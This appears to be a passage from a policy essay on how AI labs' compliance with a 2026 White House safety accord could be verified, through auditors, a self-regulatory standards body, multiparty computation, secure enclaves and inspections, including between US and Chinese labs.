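In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord and adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. At a meeting in early December, the companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

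| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

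Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. Each company also hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, so six favourable audits might rest on six different tests. Nothing on the list requires the companies to compare results.

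Before three labs can compute whether they all stayed under a limit, they have to agree on the test, the grading and the limit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body that could do this work. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may also permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

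FINRA is already an organisation of this kind for US stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body with similar powers could impose the penalties that rational MPC often needs, and government supervision might make those penalties easier to defend under competition law.

A standards body also needs less trust than a mediator, because it can publish a test's rules without seeing anybody's weights or results. But its members would have an incentive to choose a limit they could already meet. The protocol would then run correctly on labs' true results but reveal very little about danger. Outsiders can guard against this only if they can see how the body chose its rules, even when the test prompts have to stay secret.

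### Rivals in different countries

An agreement between the United States and China would be the hardest to verify. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes dialogue with China among his priorities for the task force. Anthropic has proposed a verifiable mechanism for rival labs and governments to coordinate a slowdown, and has said it would take part if its rivals verifiably did.

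Most of the arrangements that might work among American labs depend on institutions that a Chinese lab has little reason to trust. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab giving six employees of a Californian non-profit free access to its internal systems, or an American lab giving a Chinese institute the same access. No court has authority over both sides, so a fine would work only if both had deposited money with someone in a third country. The leading enclaves don't solve the problem either, because they come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American, and a government has far more resources for attacking a chip than the researchers who have repeatedly broken these protections.

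Cryptography is therefore more attractive here than among labs that could share an auditor. Two governments can each write their own software for an MPC protocol and exchange public keys in person, without agreeing on any institution. But the thresholds for replacing a mediator are harder to meet if each government can direct its own labs, because a group of three American and three Chinese labs then has to withstand a coalition of three. That rules out every option in the table of group sizes except the cryptographic ones, and those also require the designer to know roughly what each side wants.

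The larger obstacle is input substitution, because a protocol can't detect a model that one side never enters. Governments are also better than companies at hiding data centres. This is why the proposals that Scher and Thiergart describe rely so heavily on registering chips and inspecting buildings. Inspectors would be mediators of a kind, and they would see much that is unrelated to the agreement.

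Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could measure plutonium from a weapon and show inspectors only a red or green light. The owner needed to know that the instrument wouldn't reveal the weapon's design, and the inspectors needed to know that nobody had rigged it to show green. The three parties made considerable technical progress by 2002 but never put the system into use. An enclave that outputs "pass" or "fail" raises the same difficulty, and its contents are easier to swap than a warhead because a developer can copy a model in minutes and keep the original running.

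Governments might still begin with questions whose inputs both sides can check. For example, they could compare their models' scores on a shared test, if each side used models that the other could already buy or download. That wouldn't verify a slowdown, but it would give them experience with the software and procedures before anything important depended on them.

### What this conduct reveals about preferences

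In the November assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed much of the evidence, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. If that was its only reason, Anthropic wants to share an answer and keep the inputs secret, which suits MPC well. But this answer came from interviews and disputed interpretations, which nobody knows how to turn into a function.

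The redactions could also reflect less helpful preferences, such as a wish to hide embarrassing evidence. A company with that motive could give the same reason for redacting, and outsiders can't tell which motive it had without seeing what it removed. METR's right to describe the redactions narrows the possibilities but doesn't establish which is true. The cancelled computing check is even harder to interpret, because a company might drop it to save time, protect a secret or avoid the result.

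The record also does not show that labs prefer human evaluators to cryptography, because no lab has had the option of using a mature MPC system that could test a frontier model at a reasonable price. Google took part in the double-blind trials, which shows that at least one lab will use a technical substitute for trust when it is cheap. But the trials used one of Google's smaller models, and the other parties were evaluators rather than competitors.

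Voluntary tests of released models would be weak evidence that a lab wants an accurate answer, even if there were many more of them. Suppose a lab is equally likely to want an accurate answer or to prefer that nobody has one. If it would join a low-stakes test 95% of the time when it wants the answer, and 80% when it fears the answer, since refusing would look bad, then joining raises the probability that it wants the answer from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose the test covers an unreleased model, and the lab has to agree in advance to publish the score whatever it is. If it would join 60% of the time when it wants the answer and 10% when it fears it, joining raises the probability to 86%. Rivals would then have much better information for setting the size of a deposit or the number of fake rounds.
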